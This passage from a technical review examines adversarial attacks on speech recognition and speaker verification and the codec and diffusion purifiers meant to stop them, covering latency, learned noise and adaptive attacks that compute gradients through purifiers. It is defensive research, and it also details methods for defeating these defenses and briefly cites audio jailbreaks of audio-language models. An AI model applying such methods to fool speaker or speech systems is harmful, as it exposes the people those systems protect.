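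With only the first codebook, all three outputs would be 1, which would remove both perturbations but leave the clean value off by 0.2 instead of 0.1. With many more codebooks, the sums would be close to 0.80, 0.83 and 0.86, so both perturbations would remain almost unchanged.

### How easily the codes change

In real codecs, many outputs lie close to a boundary. In *StableToken*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added Gaussian noise to speech at a signal-to-noise ratio of 25 dB, which leaves the words easy to understand. They compared the codes for the clean and noisy speech using an edit distance, which works like a word error rate. For the codec SpeechTokenizer, the distance was 37% with one codebook, 56% with three and 73% with eight. Later codebooks describe finer detail, so it takes less noise to change their codes.

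A neural codec can assign different codes to identical audio. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Inconsistency in Discrete Audio Tokens*, encoded 0.2-second slices of speech twice, once alone and once as part of the full recording. The samples were identical, but the codes differed because the encoder also uses the surrounding audio. With EnCodec, a widely used codec, 47% of the codes matched when it used six codebooks, 40% with eight and 33% with eleven. The PESQ quality score rose from 2.4 to 3.0 as the number of codebooks increased from six to eleven. Listeners can hardly tell apart the audio rebuilt from the two sets of codes, so a change in the codes does not necessarily mean an audible change, let alone a successful attack.

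Training can make codes more stable. Song and colleagues built a speech encoder with five parallel quantizers that vote on each bit of the code, and trained it to give the same code with and without noise. The encoder's edit distance under the same noise was 13%. They tested it on random noise and distortion, but not on perturbations computed to change the vote.

### Do codecs discard what people cannot hear?

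The usual argument for codec purifiers is that a codec keeps what a listener needs and discards the rest. For instance, Chen and colleagues call adversarial noise redundant because it is designed to be imperceptible, and they expect quantization to remove it.

The argument assumes that everything a codec keeps is audible. Training a codec to make its output sound right helps preserve audible detail but doesn't guarantee that the codec removes everything else. A small, inaudible change can also alter a code that the codec uses to produce audible speech, as in the example above.

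Audio watermarks provide a test because they are small changes to a recording that are meant to be inaudible but readable by a program. In *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis*, Brulec, Karawade and Kinzinger (2026) passed watermarked speech through EnCodec. They compared AudioSeal, which changes the waveform, with their own DeltaMark, which changes the encoder's vectors before decoding. The table gives the percentage of clips in which a detector still found the watermark, and the percentage in which it also read all 16 bits of the message correctly.

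| EnCodec codebooks | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitrate, kbps | 24 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| AudioSeal, detected | 100 | 98 | 61 | 42 | 27 |
| AudioSeal, message read | 65 | 20 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| DeltaMark, detected | 99.9 | 99 | 93 | 55 | 7 |
| DeltaMark, message read | 84 | 76 | 37 | 4 | 0 |

AudioSeal's watermark was still detectable in nearly every clip at 12 kbps, while a third watermark, WavMark, could not be detected at any bitrate. AudioSeal's training had included EnCodec, which probably explains much of the difference. Even a version of DeltaMark trained without codec resynthesis was still detected in 91% of clips at 6 kbps.

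Brulec and colleagues also measured how much of a change to the encoder's vectors remains after decoding and encoding again. At 6 kbps, 38% of the learned watermark survived in its original direction, compared with 16% of random noise of the same size. At 24 kbps, 46% of the watermark and 24% of the noise survived. Survival therefore depends on the direction of the change. Training found directions that the codec preserves better than random ones, and an attacker could search for them with the same kind of gradients.

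DeltaMark is weaker evidence than AudioSeal about inaudible changes, because it lowered the PESQ score to 3.3, compared with 3.9 for EnCodec's encoder and decoder alone. The choice of codec also matters, since TiCodec left DeltaMark detectable in only 7% of clips and AudioSeal in none.

It is more accurate to say that codecs remove changes that do not fit the structure they preserve, which is how *NeuMark* (2026) describes the threat to watermarks. Codecs therefore give no protection against a perturbation designed to fit that structure. For this reason, Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* that lossy compression is not a reliable defense for audio-language models.

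### Detecting attacks on speaker verification

Chen and colleagues replaced the vocoder in Wu, Hsu and colleagues' score-change detector with a codec. They tested 15 variants of six open-source codecs on the VoxCeleb1 test pairs, using BIM attacks that did not account for the codec and had budgets of 5, 10 and 15. They don't give the unit for these budgets, but it is probably 16-bit sample levels, as in the vocoder study, because the undefended error rates in the two studies match almost exactly.

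The table gives the percentage of attacks detected at a budget of 10, with thresholds that falsely flag 5%, 1% or 0.1% of genuine recordings. For codecs with several variants, it shows the one with the best detection rate at the 1% setting.

| Codec | Bitrate, kbps | Codebooks | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAC | 6 | 12 | 99 | 98 | 96 |
| FunCodec | 16 | 32 | 98 | 96 | 92 |
| SpeechTokenizer | 4 | 8 | 93 | 87 | 76 |
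| AcademiCodec | 2 | 4 | 85 | 74 | 52 |
| AudioDec | 6.4 | 8 | 82 | 71 | 53 |
| EnCodec | 1.5 | 2 | 49 | 32 | 15 |

The Descript Audio Codec (DAC) did best. It also did better than the Parallel WaveGAN vocoder at every budget, and its lead was largest for the quietest attacks. At a budget of 5 and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, DAC caught 83% of attacks and Parallel WaveGAN caught 69%.

Stronger compression did not improve detection. EnCodec had the lowest bitrate and performed worst, because the score changes for genuine and attacked speech overlapped. This probably reflects the two-codebook setting rather than EnCodec itself, since a detector using EnCodec caught 91% of attacks at the strictest threshold in a separate comparison at a budget of 15. Bitrate alone does not determine detection performance either. A DAC variant with 32 codebooks at 24 kbps detected 96% of attacks, the same as the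 6 kbps version.

The same experiments directly test the redundancy claim. If the codec discarded the perturbation, attacked speech would have about the same equal error rate after resynthesis as genuine speech. The table gives both rates in percent.

| Resynthesis | Genuine | Budget 5 | Budget 10 | Budget 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 74.1 | 90.6 | 95.7 |
| DAC | 3.3 | 15.8 | 29.3 | 40.8 |
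| FunCodec | 3.5 | 27.9 | 51.0 | 66.2 |
| Parallel WaveGAN | 3.4 | 30.4 | 52.2 | 65.8 |

DAC barely affected genuine speech and removed much of the attack, but at a budget of 10 the error rate was still almost nine times as high as for genuine speech. The attacks were computed without any knowledge of the codec, yet their perturbations partly survived quantization.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that none of the codecs both removed the attack and left genuine speech undamaged. Bai and colleagues later found a similar trade-off among three codecs. DAC harmed clean speech the least but also removed the least of the attack.

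### Codecs in front of a speech recognizer

Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Capacity and Robustness in Neural Audio Codecs*, studied how the number of codebooks affects transcription. They passed LibriSpeech recordings through EnCodec, DAC and Mimi, with 2 to 32 codebooks, before transcribing them with the base versions of the recognizers Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. All attacks had an L∞ budget and were designed to corrupt the transcript, not to produce a chosen sentence.

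The first experiment used 100 iterations of PGD against the recognizer alone, on 1,000 sentences. The word error rate was typically lowest with four to eight codebooks. Using fewer damaged the speech, and using more let the perturbation through. AudioPure had the same trade-off, with an intermediate number of diffusion steps working best.

The bitrate per codebook varies between codecs, though. Mimi produces only 12.5 vectors per second, so its 32 codebooks total 4.4 kbps, about as much as six codebooks of EnCodec or DAC.

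The attacks changed more codes as the number of codebooks grew, and recordings with more changed codes had worse transcripts. But the word error rate stayed low until 80–90% of the codes had changed, then rose sharply. This fits the finding that codes can change without the sound changing. The correlation doesn't show that changed codes cause the errors, since a larger perturbation would increase both.

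An adaptive attacker needs gradients through the codec, but quantization has no useful gradients. A small change to the encoder's output has no effect within a quantization region, so the gradient there is zero, and the output jumps at the region's boundary. Prescott and colleagues first used the usual approximation, computing gradients as if the codec returned its input unchanged, and averaged them over eight slightly noisy copies. They ran this attack on 500 sentences.

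The table compares word error rates, in percent, under the two attacks at a budget of 0.01. The codecs all ran at about 4.5 kbps, except MP3, which ran at 8 kbps in the adaptive test.

| Defense | Whisper, codec ignored | Whisper, approximated gradients | wav2vec 2.0, codec ignored | wav2vec 2.0, approximated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1 | – | 23.2 | – |
| MP3 | 29.5 | 104.7 | 23.3 | 24.2 |
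| Opus | 40.5 | 32.6 | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| EnCodec, 6 codebooks | 39.0 | 11.2 | 11.7 | 10.0 |
| DAC, 6 codebooks | 26.9 | 8.7 | 10.8 | 7.8 |
| Mimi, 32 codebooks | 32.1 | 10.8 | 10.2 | 7.8 |

When the attack did not account for the codec, the neural codecs were clearly better than the older ones for wav2vec 2.0, but for Whisper only DAC beat MP3. When the attack used approximated gradients, all three neural codecs seem much better than the older ones. At twice the budget, Whisper's error rate was 16% with DAC and 107% with MP3.

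The first version of the paper took this as evidence that neural codecs remain robust under adaptive attack. But the error rate for Whisper with DAC was 27% when the attacker ignored the codec and 9% when the attacker tried to account for it. Knowing about a defense cannot make an attacker weaker, because the attacker can always use the simpler attack. The lower error rate must therefore come from a problem with the adaptive attack itself.

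A revised version of the paper confirms this. Prescott and colleagues tracked the quantity that the attack was meant to increase and found that it hardly changed. They then built SoftVQ-PGD, which computes gradients through a smooth approximation of the quantizer. This attack increased the quantity much more, and at a budget of 0.005 it generally produced the highest word error rates of the three attacks. The rise in error rates was substantial at small and medium numbers of codebooks, where the codecs had seemed to protect best.

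Under SoftVQ-PGD, there was also mostly no longer a best number of codebooks. The error rate often fell or leveled off as codebooks were added, although DAC with Whisper was an exception. This is probably because coarse quantization still damages the speech but no longer removes the perturbation, which was computed to survive it. Adding codebooks then reduces the damage with little loss of protection.

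The perturbations that survive a codec are thus the ones computed to account for its quantizer. SoftVQ-PGD also approximates the codec, so its results are only a lower bound on what an attacker can do. Prescott and colleagues did not test attacks that force a chosen sentence. Vocoders resisted those attacks much better than attacks that only garble the transcript.

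## Added delay, and what the denoising steps contribute

Most of the delay that a diffusion purifier adds comes from its denoising steps, each of which runs a large neural network. Adding the noise takes almost no time. It therefore matters how much of the protection comes from the denoising.

### Processing time, real-time factor and waiting for audio

Processing time is how long the computer works on a recording. The real-time factor is that time divided by the recording's duration. The system also has to wait for enough audio before it can begin, and a faster computer cannot shorten that delay.

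Suppose someone gives a voice assistant a five-second command, and the purifier has a real-time factor of 0.2. If it starts only when the person stops speaking, it adds a delay of 5 × 0.2 = 1 second. If it works on one-second blocks, it finishes each block while the next one is arriving, so the delay after the command ends is only the 0.2 seconds needed for the last block. But the first sound in each block reaches the recognizer 1.2 seconds late, which matters if the assistant is meant to react while the person is talking.

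With a real-time factor of 1.5, blocks arrive faster than the system can process them. The first is ready after 2.5 seconds and the fifth after 8.5, so the assistant has to wait 3.5 seconds after the command ends. Each further second of speech adds half a second to that wait.

Systems that clean up live calls use much shorter blocks, called frames. Lay, Makarov and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Buffer for Online Generative Speech Enhancement*, define algorithmic latency as the delay that would remain on infinitely fast hardware:

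$$\frac{n_{\mathrm{fft}}}{f_s} + \frac{d\,h_s}{f_s}$$

Here $n_{\mathrm{fft}}$ is the number of samples in a frame, $h_s$ the number of new samples in each frame, $f_s$ the sampling rate and $d$ the number of later frames that the system waits for. With 32-millisecond frames, a new frame every 16 milliseconds and nine frames of look-ahead, the latency is 32 + 9 × 16 = 176 milliseconds. The system must also process each frame within 16 milliseconds, before the next one arrives.

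The tolerable delay depends on how slow the rest of the system is. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) timed ten open-source models, which took an average of 2.3 seconds to respond to plainly harmful spoken requests and 5.4 seconds to respond to requests that all ten answered. A separate guard model that screened the input took 0.14 seconds. A quarter of a second for purification is small compared with the ten models' response times. But those times are for complete responses, and live assistants, which the study did not test, can start talking before they finish composing an answer.

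### AudioPure's timings

Wu and colleagues timed AudioPure on 100 clips of about one second each, using an RTX 3090 graphics card. The times include running the digit classifier.

| Purification step $n^*$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per clip | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 1.48 | 2.01 | 2.68 |

The first diffusion step adds 0.46 seconds and each later step adds about 0.24, so roughly 0.2 seconds of the delay is fixed, regardless of the number of steps. With the default three steps, the system takes slightly longer to process a clip than the clip lasts, so it would slowly fall behind on continuous speech cut into such clips.

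Bai and colleagues measured much lower figures in their July 2026 study of learned noise for speaker verification. Three-step AudioPure had a real-time factor of 0.21, including the time for the verifier. They used the same model of graphics card, so the card can't explain the fivefold difference.

The length of the recordings probably explains much of the difference. A graphics card processes many samples in parallel, so a long recording takes less time per second of audio than a short one. It also spreads any fixed overhead over more audio. Bai and colleagues used VoxCeleb recordings, which usually last several seconds. If theirs averaged eight seconds, each extra step took about half a second per recording, which is about twice as long as a step took Wu and colleagues, for eight times as much audio.

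Software and network size may also affect the delay. Wu and colleagues used a general solver for stochastic differential equations to run the reverse process and to compute the gradients for their attacks. Bai and colleagues trained their own denoiser, based on DiffWave's design. Adding it to their system raised the real-time factor by only 0.003 on a newer card, an L40S. One-step AudioPure added about 0.04 on the same card.

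Wu and colleagues report seconds per clip, while Bai and colleagues report real-time factors, so their figures are not directly comparable. The comparisons below use only the later study, which ran all purifiers on the same equipment.

Guo and colleagues timed WavePurifier on yet another setup. Purifying a five-second command took 8.9 seconds on a desktop computer and 0.58 seconds on a server with eight graphics cards, or real-time factors of about 1.8 and 0.12. Diffusion accounted for 8.8 seconds of the desktop time and 0.44 seconds of the server time. The two speech recognizers took 4 and 9 seconds on the desktop, so purification roughly tripled the wait for the first and doubled it for the second. Guo and colleagues think such a purifier would likely run on cloud servers.

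### Noise without denoising

Bai and colleagues tested what the denoising contributes by running AudioPure with and without its reverse half in front of ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used speaker verification model. They used 4,000 pairs of VoxCeleb1 recordings, half from the same speaker and half from different speakers. They attacked the model with MI-FGSM, an iterative L∞ method that carries some of each step's direction into the next. The attack ran for 50 iterations with a budget of 30, apparently in 16-bit sample levels (about 0.0009), and did not account for the purifier. Without a defense, the equal error rate was 1.25% on genuine speech and 69.35% on attacked speech. The table gives error rates in percent and real-time factors (RTF) on an RTX 3090.

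| Steps | Full, genuine | Full, attacked | Full, RTF | Noise only, genuine | Noise only, attacked | Noise only, RTF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.90 | 3.85 | 0.078 | 2.80 | 4.05 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 4.35 | 4.70 | 0.133 | 4.15 | 4.90 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 7.00 | 0.212 | 5.70 | 5.95 | 0.007 |

One full step of noising and denoising cuts the error rate under attack from 69.35% to 3.85%. Noising alone cuts it to 4.05% in about a tenth of the time. Both times include the verifier's own processing, which accounts for most of the noising-only time.

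The 0.2-point difference is about four of the 2,000 same-speaker pairs, and repeated measurements vary by more than that. For example, two-step AudioPure's error rate under the same attack was 4.70% in this experiment and 5.10% in another from the same study.

When Bai and colleagues kept the scaling of the forward process but left out the noise, the error rate under attack stayed at 69.35%, so the protection comes from the random noise.

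One step adds very little else. In DiffWave's schedule, $\beta_1 = 0.0001$, so the forward half computes

$$x_1 = \sqrt{0.9999}\;x + \sqrt{0.0001}\;z \approx 0.99995\,x + 0.01\,z$$

This is nearly the same as adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, an older defense that needs no neural network. Bai and colleagues also tested plain noise and found error rates of 2.95% on genuine speech and 3.80% under the same attack. Averaged over attacks of 10, 50 and 200 iterations, plain noise and one-step AudioPure differed by less than 0.1 points for each of three attack methods. The success rate of the query-based attack FAKEBOB fell from 77% to 3.1% with plain noise and 2.9% with AudioPure.

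Plain noise works about as well as AudioPure in a score-change detector. At a 1% false alarm rate, the detector catches 94.6% of attacks with plain noise and 94.8% with AudioPure.

One-step AudioPure may not remove the noise it adds, though. Under Wu and colleagues' definition, the last reverse step adds fresh noise with variance $\beta_1$, the same variance as the noise added by a single forward step. If their program follows this definition, the purifier subtracts noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 and then adds the same amount back.

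The sound quality measurements fit this. On attacked speech, AudioPure and plain noise both scored 1.44 on PESQ, an estimate of perceived quality. The ratio of speech to error was 12.5 dB for AudioPure and 12.4 dB for plain noise. A working denoiser should have clearly improved both figures, so we can learn little from the one-step comparison about what denoising can do.

Two and three steps are a better test because, even if the last reverse step adds noise back, the output after three steps should contain noise of about 0.01 instead of 0.0245. Yet with three steps, the full purifier had a higher error rate than noising alone, on both genuine and attacked speech. One likely reason is that its diffusion model was trained on single spoken digits but tested on interviews.

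Joshi and colleagues found something similar when identifying 40 speakers, where noise alone protected about as well as noise followed by a vocoder. But Bai and colleagues' finding applies only to attacks computed without the purifier. When they computed the attack through the defense, plain noise did much worse than AudioPure.

### Learning which noise to add

If noise does most of the work, a better purifier might come from better noise. The Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor (PnP), the method that Bai and colleagues propose, uses a network with DiffWave's architecture to choose part of the noise for each recording. It replaces the Gaussian noise in the forward process with

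$$\varepsilon(x) = 0.7\,u(x) + \sqrt{1-0.7^2}\;z$$

where $u(x)$ is the network's output, scaled to a fixed size, and $z$ is ordinary Gaussian noise. The purified recording is $\hat{x} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_n}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_n}\,\varepsilon(x)$, and the reverse half is optional.

To train the network, they take a clean recording $x$ and an attacked version of it, add the predicted noise to both, and pass the results $\hat{x}$ and $\hat{x}_{\mathrm{adv}}$ to a speaker verifier whose weights stay fixed. The main loss is

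$$\max\big(0,\,0.9 - s(x,\hat{x})\big) + \max\big(0,\,0.9 - s(x,\hat{x}_{\mathrm{adv}})\big)$$

where $s$ is the verifier's similarity score. The loss falls as both noisy recordings come to resemble the clean speaker, and training stops pushing once a score reaches 0.9. A further term penalizes loud noise.

One step of learned noise outperforms plain noise of about the same strength mainly on genuine speech, where its equal error rate is 1.75%, compared with 2.95% for plain noise. Under attack, the two perform similarly, and plain noise is slightly better against 50-iteration MI-FGSM.

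The method is less convenient than purification usually is, because training requires attacked recordings and access to a verifier's gradients. But it also works with verifiers it wasn't trained on. Bai and colleagues trained it only with ECAPA-TDNN, using PGD attacks with an L2 budget, then placed it in front of three other models and attacked each with MI-FGSM. Error rates fell from 57–70% to 0.7–2.9%.

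The diffusion-style weighting in the formula for $\hat{x}$ also matters. A simpler variant, PnP-Gaussian, adds the learned noise directly to the recording. This raised the error rate on genuine speech to 4.3% and made the speech so noisy that Whisper got 24% of the words wrong.

### Speed, errors and sound quality

The table compares the study's main purifiers, run on an L40S graphics card. Error rates are in percent. The last three columns are for speech attacked with 50-iteration MI-FGSM. To calculate the word error rate, Bai and colleagues compared Whisper's transcripts of the purified recordings with its transcripts of the clean ones. They measured sound quality for only some of the purifiers.

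| Purifier | Real-time factor | Equal error rate, genuine | Equal error rate, attacked | PESQ | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.25 | 69.35 | 3.78 | 4.7 |
| *Diffusion* | | | | | |
| DAP | 0.072 | 1.65 | 28.15 | – | – |
| AudioPure, one step | 0.050 | 2.90 | 3.85 | 1.44 | 8.6 |
| *Codec* | | | | | |
| DAC | 0.017 | 1.70 | 18.85 | – | – |
| SpeechTokenizer | 0.018 | 2.50 | 9.85 | 1.99 | 10.1 |
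| AcademiCodec | 0.017 | 5.35 | 8.65 | – | – |
| *Plain noise* | | | | | |
| Standard deviation 0.005 | 0.006 | 2.20 | 4.75 | – | – |
| Standard deviation 0.01 | 0.006 | 2.95 | 3.80 | 1.44 | 8.5 |
| Standard deviation 0.02 | 0.006 | 4.35 | 5.30 | – | – |
| *Learned noise* | | | | | |
| One step | 0.014 | 1.75 | 4.45 | 1.61 | 6.2 |
| Two steps | 0.014 | 2.40 | 4.10 | 1.17 | 9.6 |
| One step, then its own denoiser | 0.017 | 2.35 | 5.45 | 3.59 | 5.8 |

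All of these are fast enough for a recorded command. On this expensive card, AudioPure would take a quarter of a second to process a five-second recording, and a codec would take less than a tenth of a second. The choice between them therefore depends more on errors and sound quality than on speed, unless the purifier has to run on a phone or a smart speaker, which the study did not test.

DAP and DAC barely affect genuine speech but let much of the attack through. When the attack ran for 200 iterations instead of 50, the error rate fell to 20% for DAP and 14% for DAC, because the extra iterations fitted the perturbation more closely to the verifier without a purifier. An attacker who took the purifier into account would not have this problem.

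Sound quality drops a lot for every method that leaves noise in the recording. Two steps of learned noise sound the worst in the table. The learned schedule rises more steeply than DiffWave's, so the second step brings the noise to about 0.035, three and a half times the level after the first.

Bai and colleagues trained a denoiser specifically on the learned noise. It improves speech quality, raising PESQ from 1.61 to 3.59, close to the score of the attacked recording before purification. It does not improve security in this study, since the equal error rate rises by about one point under attack and 0.6 points on genuine speech.

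AudioPure's own denoiser barely reduced the same learned noise, leaving PESQ at 1.62. Bai and colleagues attribute this to its training on Gaussian noise. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, because the denoiser did no better with Gaussian noise. The last step may add noise back, which would explain both results.

Better sound doesn't guarantee fewer transcription errors. On 1,000 clean LibriSpeech sentences, Whisper's word error rate was 3.9% without a purifier, 3.2% with either AudioPure or plain noise, and 4.8% with learned noise and its denoiser, even though the denoised speech sounded far better. It's odd that added noise helped, and Bai and colleagues don't explain it. Differences of less than a point may not mean much, but these results give no sign that a slight hiss harms a modern recognizer on clearly read speech. Denoising may be worth the time for older recognizers or for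 people who listen to the result.

### Ways to shorten the denoising

Taking fewer steps is the simplest way to reduce the delay, and researchers have tested it thoroughly on adversarial speech. In Wu and colleagues' timings, going from three steps to one nearly halves the total time. But one step protected their digit classifier far less well than three against larger perturbations, so a faster purifier may protect only against smaller ones. Choosing the number of steps for each recording does not necessarily save time. In Bai and colleagues' tests, sample-specific noise injection had a real-time factor of 1.085, about 20 times that of a fixed single step.

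DGAP, Kayhan and Yan's deepfake defense, spares most ordinary users the slow, strong purification, but they still have to wait for the light purification and a second run of the detector.

One-shot denoising adds a large amount of noise and removes it with a single use of the network:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x_n - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_n}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_n,n)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_n}}$$

For $n=1$, this is the ordinary reverse step without the fresh noise. For larger $n$, it replaces many steps with one. Wu and colleagues used it on spoken digits to remove noise that would otherwise take more than 60 steps. They wanted to prove robustness through randomized smoothing, in which a classifier votes over many noisy copies of a recording. If the majority is large enough, no perturbation below a certain L2 size can change the result. They used 100,000 copies per recording, which rules out live use. They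 did not test one-shot denoising as an ordinary purifier under attack, so its value for reducing delay is unknown.

Distillation trains a model to reproduce in one or a few steps what a slower diffusion model does in many. Wu and colleagues suggested it as future work, and researchers have since tried it on images. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) purifies an image in a single step. Its training includes adversarial perturbations, which differ from the Gaussian noise that diffusion models usually learn to remove, and it uses the edges in the incoming image to keep the output close to the original. *DBLP* (2025) trains a model to produce the same clean image whether or not the starting image was perturbed. Neither was tested on speech, which has no edges to guide the model, though a spectrogram might provide something similar.

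Both methods also use latent diffusion, in which the diffusion model works on a compressed representation of the input and a decoder rebuilds the rest. The closest equivalent tested on adversarial speech is DAP's two-stage successor, which purifies mel spectrograms. Bai and colleagues did not include it in their timings.

### Streaming audio

None of these purifiers has been shown to protect a system on streaming audio, where the output must begin before the speaker has finished. A low real-time factor on complete recordings doesn't show that a purifier would work on live speech. DiffWave's filters use audio from both before and after each sample, so a live version would have to wait for the later audio or do without it. WavePurifier needs a spectrogram window of 256 frames before it can start.

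Of these defenses, only plain noise can in principle avoid adding delay, because a program can add it to each sample as it arrives. But plain noise protects poorly against an attacker who takes it into account.

Work on ordinary noise and distortion suggests that streaming diffusion is technically feasible. Earlier diffusion models for speech enhancement often needed more than 30 network evaluations for good results, too many to repeat for every frame. Lay and colleagues avoid this with a buffer of recent frames, where the newest frames are the noisiest and older ones are progressively cleaner. Each time a frame arrives, a single network evaluation denoises every frame in the buffer by one step. Each frame therefore gets several denoising steps while it waits in the buffer, but the wait adds delay. Their system runs on consumer graphics cards with an algorithmic latency of 32 to 176 milliseconds.

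Flow matching, a relative of diffusion that learns a path from noise to clean data, has reached even shorter delays:

- Hsieh and Braun (2025), in *Towards Real-Time Generative Speech Restoration with Flow-Matching*, reported a total latency of 20 milliseconds. Five network evaluations worked about as well as 20.
- *Real-Time Streamable Generative Speech Restoration with Flow Matching* (2025) describes a system with a total latency below 50 milliseconds. An earlier version generated waveforms from mel spectrograms with a latency of 48 milliseconds on consumer hardware, and beat the vocoder HiFi-GAN.
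- Braun (2026), in *Real-time Speech Restoration using Data Prediction Mean Flows*, cut the computation by a factor of 120 compared with the best existing methods, at similar audio quality. The only algorithmic latency comes from computing the spectrogram.

These systems remove background noise, echo, gaps and codec artifacts, but their developers did not test them against adversarial perturbations. Bai and colleagues' trained denoiser showed that good restoration is no evidence of protection. A streaming purifier might need to add its own noise before such a model cleans the speech, and the amount of noise could matter more than how well the model cleans.

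Attackers are ahead in handling live audio. *VoiceBlock* presents a neural network that adds adversarial changes to an audio stream in real time to keep speaker recognition systems from identifying the person talking. The network continuously adjusts a filter on the outgoing audio instead of computing a separate perturbation for each finished recording.

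## Attacks that compute gradients through the purifier

Plain noise protected speaker verification about as well as AudioPure in Bai and colleagues' experiments, but only when the attacker ignored the purifier. An adaptive attack on a diffusion purifier takes a lot of computation, so researchers often take shortcuts. A shortcut that gives a poor gradient weakens the attack and makes the defense look stronger than it is.

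### The chain rule through the denoising steps

Let $x$ be the incoming recording, $x_{n^*}$ the noised one, $x_0$ the purified one and $L$ the loss. The chain rule works back from the loss one step at a time:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_n} = \left(\frac{\partial x_{n-1}}{\partial x_n}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{n-1}}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{n^*}}\;\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{n^*}}$$

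Forward noising contributes only a constant, 0.9997 for three-step AudioPure, because the noise doesn't depend on the recording. The difficult part is the matrix for each reverse step:

$$\frac{\partial x_{n-1}}{\partial x_n} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_n}}\left(I - \frac{\beta_n}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_n}}\,\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta}{\partial x_n}\right)$$

The purifier's Jacobian matrix contains the derivative of the whole denoising network. The software multiplies the gradient by this matrix by backpropagating through the network, without ever writing the matrix out.

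Suppose the network treats any change in some direction entirely as noise. AudioPure's three reverse steps then multiply the change by about a half, a third and zero in turn. The gradient in that direction is correctly zero because the purifier removes the change. A change that doesn't affect the noise estimate passes through at nearly full size. Exact gradients therefore point the attacker to perturbations that survive purification.

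### Memory and two ways to save it

Backpropagating through the purifier requires storing the intermediate results of every denoising step, so memory use grows with the number of steps. In one example from *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025), five steps of a 2 GB image model needed up to 25 GB of memory. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim could fit at most 20 steps into 40 GB. DiffPure, the image purifier on which AudioPure is based, can use 100 steps.

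One remedy is gradient checkpointing, which recomputes the steps. The program saves only the random noise and the data passed between steps. During the backward pass, it reruns one step at a time, computes the exact gradient through it and discards the intermediate results. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, found that this kept memory use on the graphics card constant and doubled the running time.

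The adjoint method saves memory by reconstructing the earlier denoising states instead of storing them. It treats denoising as a continuous process described by a differential equation, and solves a second equation that carries the gradient back along the same path. The gradient would be exact if the steps were infinitely small. With finite steps, the reconstructed states can drift away from the real ones, so the gradient is computed along a different path from the one the purifier took.

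Recomputation gives exact gradients in principle, but programming errors can make them inaccurate. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) reports problems in all earlier implementations for diffusion purifiers. In one, rounding could make the program call the network at slightly different time steps in the forward and backward passes.

A more serious error is to compute the gradient without one of the paths from the input to the output. MimicDiffusion, an image purifier, starts from pure noise and uses the incoming image only to guide the denoising. MimicDiffusion reported accuracy of about 92% under attack, but the attack had no usable gradient through the guidance. When Kassis and colleagues included that gradient, accuracy fell to 26–28%, even with a majority vote over 128 purified copies. Speech purifiers can have such paths too. For example, DAP's diffusion model is also conditioned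 on a spectrogram of the incoming recording, so an attack that left out the spectrogram's gradient would be too weak.

### Averaging over random draws

AudioPure draws new noise every time it runs, so the gradient from a single run is partly specific to that noise. An attacker wants a perturbation that works for most draws, and therefore averages over $K$ of them:

$$\nabla_x\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L\big(F(P(x,z_k)),\,y\big)$$

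Here $P$ is the purifier, $F$ the model and $z_k$ the noise in draw $k$. Averaging the gradient over draws is called expectation over transformation. With too few draws the average is unreliable, but each extra draw requires another pass through the purifier. Image studies often use 10 or 20 draws, and Kassis and colleagues used up to 128. Averaging reduces only random error, so if the adjoint method gives a gradient that is wrong in the same way every time, the average will be wrong too.

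*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that averaging can weaken an attack, and proposes concentrating on the draws for which the purifier is vulnerable. Kassis and colleagues found that this helped little once they had corrected the gradients. Against DiffPure, accuracy under a majority vote was 38% with the selective attack and 39% with the ordinary one. Against a guided purifier, the selective attack was clearly weaker, leaving accuracy at 25% compared with 17% for the ordinary attack.

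Randomness also affects how researchers should count successes, because an attacked input may fool the model after one purification and fail after the next. One success is enough for an attacker who can try ten times, as with a login, but if the system purifies ten copies and takes a majority vote, most of the copies have to fool the model.

### Approximating part of the backward pass

In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner proposed backward pass differentiable approximation for operations without a useful gradient, such as rounding or a codec's quantization. The attacker runs the real operation in the forward pass but replaces it with a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient. The simplest stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. It works well for rounding because a rounded value stays close to the original.

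Attacking with approximate gradients works badly when the purifier changes its input substantially. In Joshi and colleagues' speaker-identification test, accuracy with a vocoder was 99.5% under attacks that used approximate gradients and 0.8% under attacks that used exact ones. For DiffPure, Lee and Kim measured 81% accuracy when the attack used the identity function's gradient in place of the purifier's, and 47% when it computed gradients through a denoising process that removed the same amount of noise in fewer steps.

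Approximating the purifier's gradients with a trained network does not necessarily improve an attack. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack that used a second neural network to supply gradients for a diffusion purifier left accuracy at 69%, no lower than without an attack. Exact gradients reduced accuracy to about 28%, but the purifier in that test was weaker, with only nine steps, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

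### Repeated attacks on DiffPure

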